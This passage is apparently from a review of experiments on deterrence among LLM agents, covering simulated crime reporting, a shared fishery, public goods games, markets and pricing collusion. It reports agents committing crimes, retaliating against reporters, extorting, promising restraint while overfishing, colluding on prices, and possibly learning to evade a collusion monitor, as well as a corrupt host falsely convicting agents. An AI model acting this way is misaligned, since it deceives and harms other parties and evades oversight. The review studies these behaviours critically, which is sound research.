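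Victims and witnesses could report crimes. Under one regime, a correct report succeeded with a probability taken from New South Wales police figures, ranging from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. Under the other, every action left a signed entry in a record, so a correct report always succeeded. The agents' instructions truthfully described the regime in force.

| Where agents could report | Proof | Crimes | By one agent, Anchor | By the other nine | Proven reports per 100 crimes |
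|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Police station | Human rates | 267 | 249 | 18 | 6 |
| Police station | Certain | 260 | 251 | 9 | 4 |
| Anywhere | Human rates | 154 | 126 | 28 | 14 |
| Anywhere | Certain | 118 | 107 | 11 | 31 |

Each row totals five runs, which lasted three days in the first three rows and two days in the last two. When agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, few did, and enforcement did not reduce total crime. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third of crimes, and crime was lower when proof was certain in four of five pairs of runs.

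Even then, agents could expect to gain from crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation, the most common crime, and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. A rational agent would stop only if it expected punishment at least 38% of the time, and the highest rate in the table is 31%. With a third of crimes reported, the penalty would have had to be about 240 points if every report were proven and 500 if reports were proven at human rates. The agents never faced an adequate deterrent, so the experiment cannot show that they ignore one.

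The study also tested deterrence mainly on one agent, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the experiment that allowed reports from anywhere. Anchor's profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, the length of one turn. Crime did not clearly change when the researchers switched off the effects of influence, which suggests that Anchor was following its profile rather than pursuing the reward.

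The other nine agents seem more responsive than Anchor, since their crimes fell by 61% and Anchor's by 15%. Hyland-Wood and colleagues credit the nine with the overall fall from 154 crimes to 118, but Anchor's crimes fell by 19 and theirs by 17. The nine may have been responding to words more than to punishments. In the police-station experiment, they committed fewer crimes when proof was certain, even though fewer reports succeeded under that regime (11, compared with 17). Its instructions included the sentence "a reported crime is always proven", and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of this sentence from that of the proof. With five runs per condition, they did not test for statistical significance.

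Reporting was also dangerous, even when proof was certain. Across the two experiments, offenders committed 93 crimes against agents that had reported them.

When the software blocked all use of the crime tools, no crimes occurred in any run. In the police-station experiment, it blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. The absence of crimes reflects the software's block and isn't evidence of the agents' restraint. In one run where the software allowed a quota of each crime, agents used up their quota of intimidation and moved on to punching.

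Prevention also depends on who runs the software. In the last experiment, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which hosted the system that blocked and judged crimes. When that host cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes. None of the 42 complaints against them succeeded, while all 55 of the host's false accusations did. When each organisation checked the others' entries itself, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions. Agents from the other two organisations kept complaining to the corrupt host, filing 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the record system they tested, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

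### Threats in a shared fishery

In Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), *The Subtle Art of Defection*, some agents announce their threats. Four agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, talking before each catch, and overfishing destroys the stock. Three play normally. The fourth follows a plan for one of six kinds of uncooperative behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the agent does | Effect on a GPT-4.1-mini group |
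|---|---|---|
| Greedy exploitation | Takes as much as it can | Almost immediate collapse |
| First-mover advantage | Takes a large share early, leaving the others little choice | Almost immediate collapse |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens to take everything if opposed | Somewhat slower collapse, heavy overfishing |
| Panic buying | Overfishes early for fear that others will | Somewhat slower collapse, heavy overfishing |
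| Strategic deception | Promises restraint while planning to overfish | Slower collapse |
| Punishment | Cooperates until someone exceeds a limit, then overfishes | Longest survival |

When all the agents cooperated, GPT-4.1-mini groups lasted all 12 rounds and never overfished. With one uncooperative agent, they lasted 5.2 rounds on average across the six types of such agent, and 34% of catches exceeded the sustainable level. GPT-5-mini groups lasted 6 rounds, with 17% of catches above that level. Llama-3.3-70B groups lasted only 8 rounds even when all four agents cooperated, and 2 when one did not.

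The punisher comes closer to deterrence than the agent in the "threat" condition, which is an extortioner. In a sample plan, the punisher warns that it will take 40 units every round if anyone takes more than 8. It does so permanently after another agent takes 15, so its strategy is a grim trigger announced in advance. But cooperative GPT-4.1-mini agents took an average of 10 units per round without harming the stock, so a limit of 8 would lead to punishment for ordinary fishing. The punishment also ruins everyone. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report a survival rate of zero for GPT-4.1-mini across the six types, so even the groups with a punisher apparently collapsed.

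These groups also did not overfish when left alone, so the warning had nothing to deter. A better test would put the punisher in a group with a greedy agent, or with models that overfish without provocation.

### When agents have to run the punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let agents choose whether they can be punished. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each receives 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.6 and shares them equally. Before contributing, each agent joins either a group whose members can sanction one another or one without sanctions. In the sanctioning group, a member can spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. If all seven join this group, an agent that contributes nothing gains about 15 tokens compared with contributing all 20.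 If each of the other six spent one token to punish it, they would take 18 tokens from it, which is enough to deter it.

| Model | Chose the sanctioning group | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% |
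| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% |

The two o1 reasoning models often avoided the sanctioning group and contributed little, but o3-mini, another reasoning model, always joined at its medium setting. The most cooperative models rarely punished. GPT-4o never did, and Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people in a similar experiment punished more often than they rewarded. The threat of punishment may still have deterred these models, since an effective threat need not be carried out, but they may simply have been inclined to contribute.

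That inclination seems to have disappeared in newer models, at least when researchers tell them to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four one-shot dilemmas. All but the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected, with or without reasoning. The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation rational. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The second column gives results for a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

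| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repetition and reputation rely on agents to punish defectors later. Contracts attach automatic payments to actions, so defectors face a guaranteed fine. A mediator acts for the agents that delegate to it and can defect on their behalf if the other side does not delegate. Neither contracts nor mediators require an agent to carry out a threat after a defection.

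The prisoner's dilemma in these tests is the game between A and B with 1 added to every payoff, so grim trigger needs a δ of at least 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues found that raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 did not affect cooperation under repetition. A rational agent might not react either, because this whole range is above the threshold. Under reputation, cooperation rose when another round became less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

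The models punished bad reputations, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, which weakens the incentive to keep a good record. The payoffs are also unfavourable, since they lie exactly on Heller and Mohlin's boundary for cooperation based on records of past actions.

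#### A mediator, a court and private sanctions

Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen (2026), *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. In this simulated market, 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and need the other two. An agent can accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the researchers added programs that always cheat.

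| Mechanism | Average payoff of honest agents, rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees both deliveries | 359 | 1,556 |
| Outside regulator with escalating fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Court | 206 | 852 |
| Private sanctions | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. Under private sanctions, an agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another, but agents left the punishing to others. A complaint to the court cost 1, and the court checked it against a public ledger. Few victims complained, and Ng and Shen think the fee and the fine for false complaints put them off. But a successful complaint brought 3 in compensation, so a victim with a valid one would have gained 2 overall, and self-interest does not explain why so few complained.

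A court that nobody uses should leave the market as it was, so disuse does not explain the poor results either. Both institutions fell far behind communication alone in the first 50 rounds, before the cheating programs arrived. Chance may be part of the reason, because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. After round 50, the comparison also favours prevention by design, because punishment cannot deter a program that always cheats. In a later test of the mediator, replacing these programs with language models told to sabotage the market raised honest agents' payoffs by 14%.

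Contracts probably produced different results because agents made them in different ways. In *CoopEval*, each agent proposed a contract, the group voted, and every player usually accepted the winning contract before a single game. In the market, agents negotiated a separate contract for each trade. They rejected or ignored 1,448 of 4,817 proposals and breached 21% of the contracts that fell due. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate.

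### Fines from outside the market

An outside authority avoids the problem of finding an agent willing to punish. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability prompt, prices settled 57% of the way from the one-shot equilibrium to the monopoly price. A sentence warning that a regulator was watching and might impose penalties lowered this to 24%, although no penalties existed. When agents instead received no warning but lost part of their profit if prices stayed high, the figure was 8%. Garra ran each version only seven times and calls the results exploratory.

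In the first treatment, the agents were threatened with punishment but not punished. In the second, they were punished without being threatened. They did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator. They may have learned only that high prices earned less.

Some collusion would still have been profitable under the formula. Each firm would keep about 17 per period at a constant monopoly price, less than the 22 it would earn at the one-shot equilibrium, but about 27 at a price 40% of the way from the equilibrium to the monopoly price. A cartel that knew the formula would have settled near this intermediate price, well above the prices the agents ended up charging.

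In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) published the rules and told agents when they had broken them. Two firms chose quantities of two products, and collusion meant dividing the market so that each firm dominated one product. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either both on the same model or in mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition. A program checked public data for signs of market division and responded first with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension.

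| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban without enforcement | 44.4% |
| Published rules with sanctions | 5.6% |

Firms responded to more than the threat of fines. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so most firms broke the rules before they changed course. Each round, firms also received a notice with their status and advice on how to recover it, which may have helped as much as the fines. The program looked for the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms could have learned to avoid those patterns while colluding in other ways.

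Garra's warning, which mentioned penalties, seemed to work much better than this written ban, which had no enforcement behind it. The difference may also depend on how easily the agents could recognise collusion. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, the agents cut their prices almost to cost. But in the quantity game, GPT-5 Mini pairs colluded slightly more under the ban. An agent told not to collude can easily see that it should charge less, but it may not see that specialising in one product is a form of collusion.

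Fines also changed these firms' behaviour far more than sanctions changed Anchor's. The firms were told to earn profit, and the fines reduced it. Anchor was told to create conflict, and sanctions against it were too rare to outweigh what it gained from a crime. A punishment seems more likely to work when it takes away what the agent was told to pursue.

### How certain was detection?

| Study | How violations come to light | Uncertainty |
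|---|---|---|
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Victims or witnesses report them | Many go unreported, and proof is random in one regime |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A program applies fixed thresholds to public data | No randomness, but collusion below the thresholds escapes |
| Garra | A formula tracks prices | The formula includes a chance of detection, but agents always pay the average penalty |
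| Ng and Shen | Agents see a public ledger of trades | None about the facts, but victims may not act |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Agents see contributions under identities that change every round | None about the amounts |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Agents see past actions exactly | None |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | The punisher's plan assumes it sees each catch | None |

Only Hyland-Wood and colleagues made punishment a matter of chance. Their proof process never convicted an innocent agent by accident, and the false convictions in their last experiment were deliberate. None of the seven studies tests the central case in Green and Porter's model, in which agents must decide whether to keep cooperating after being punished because of bad luck.
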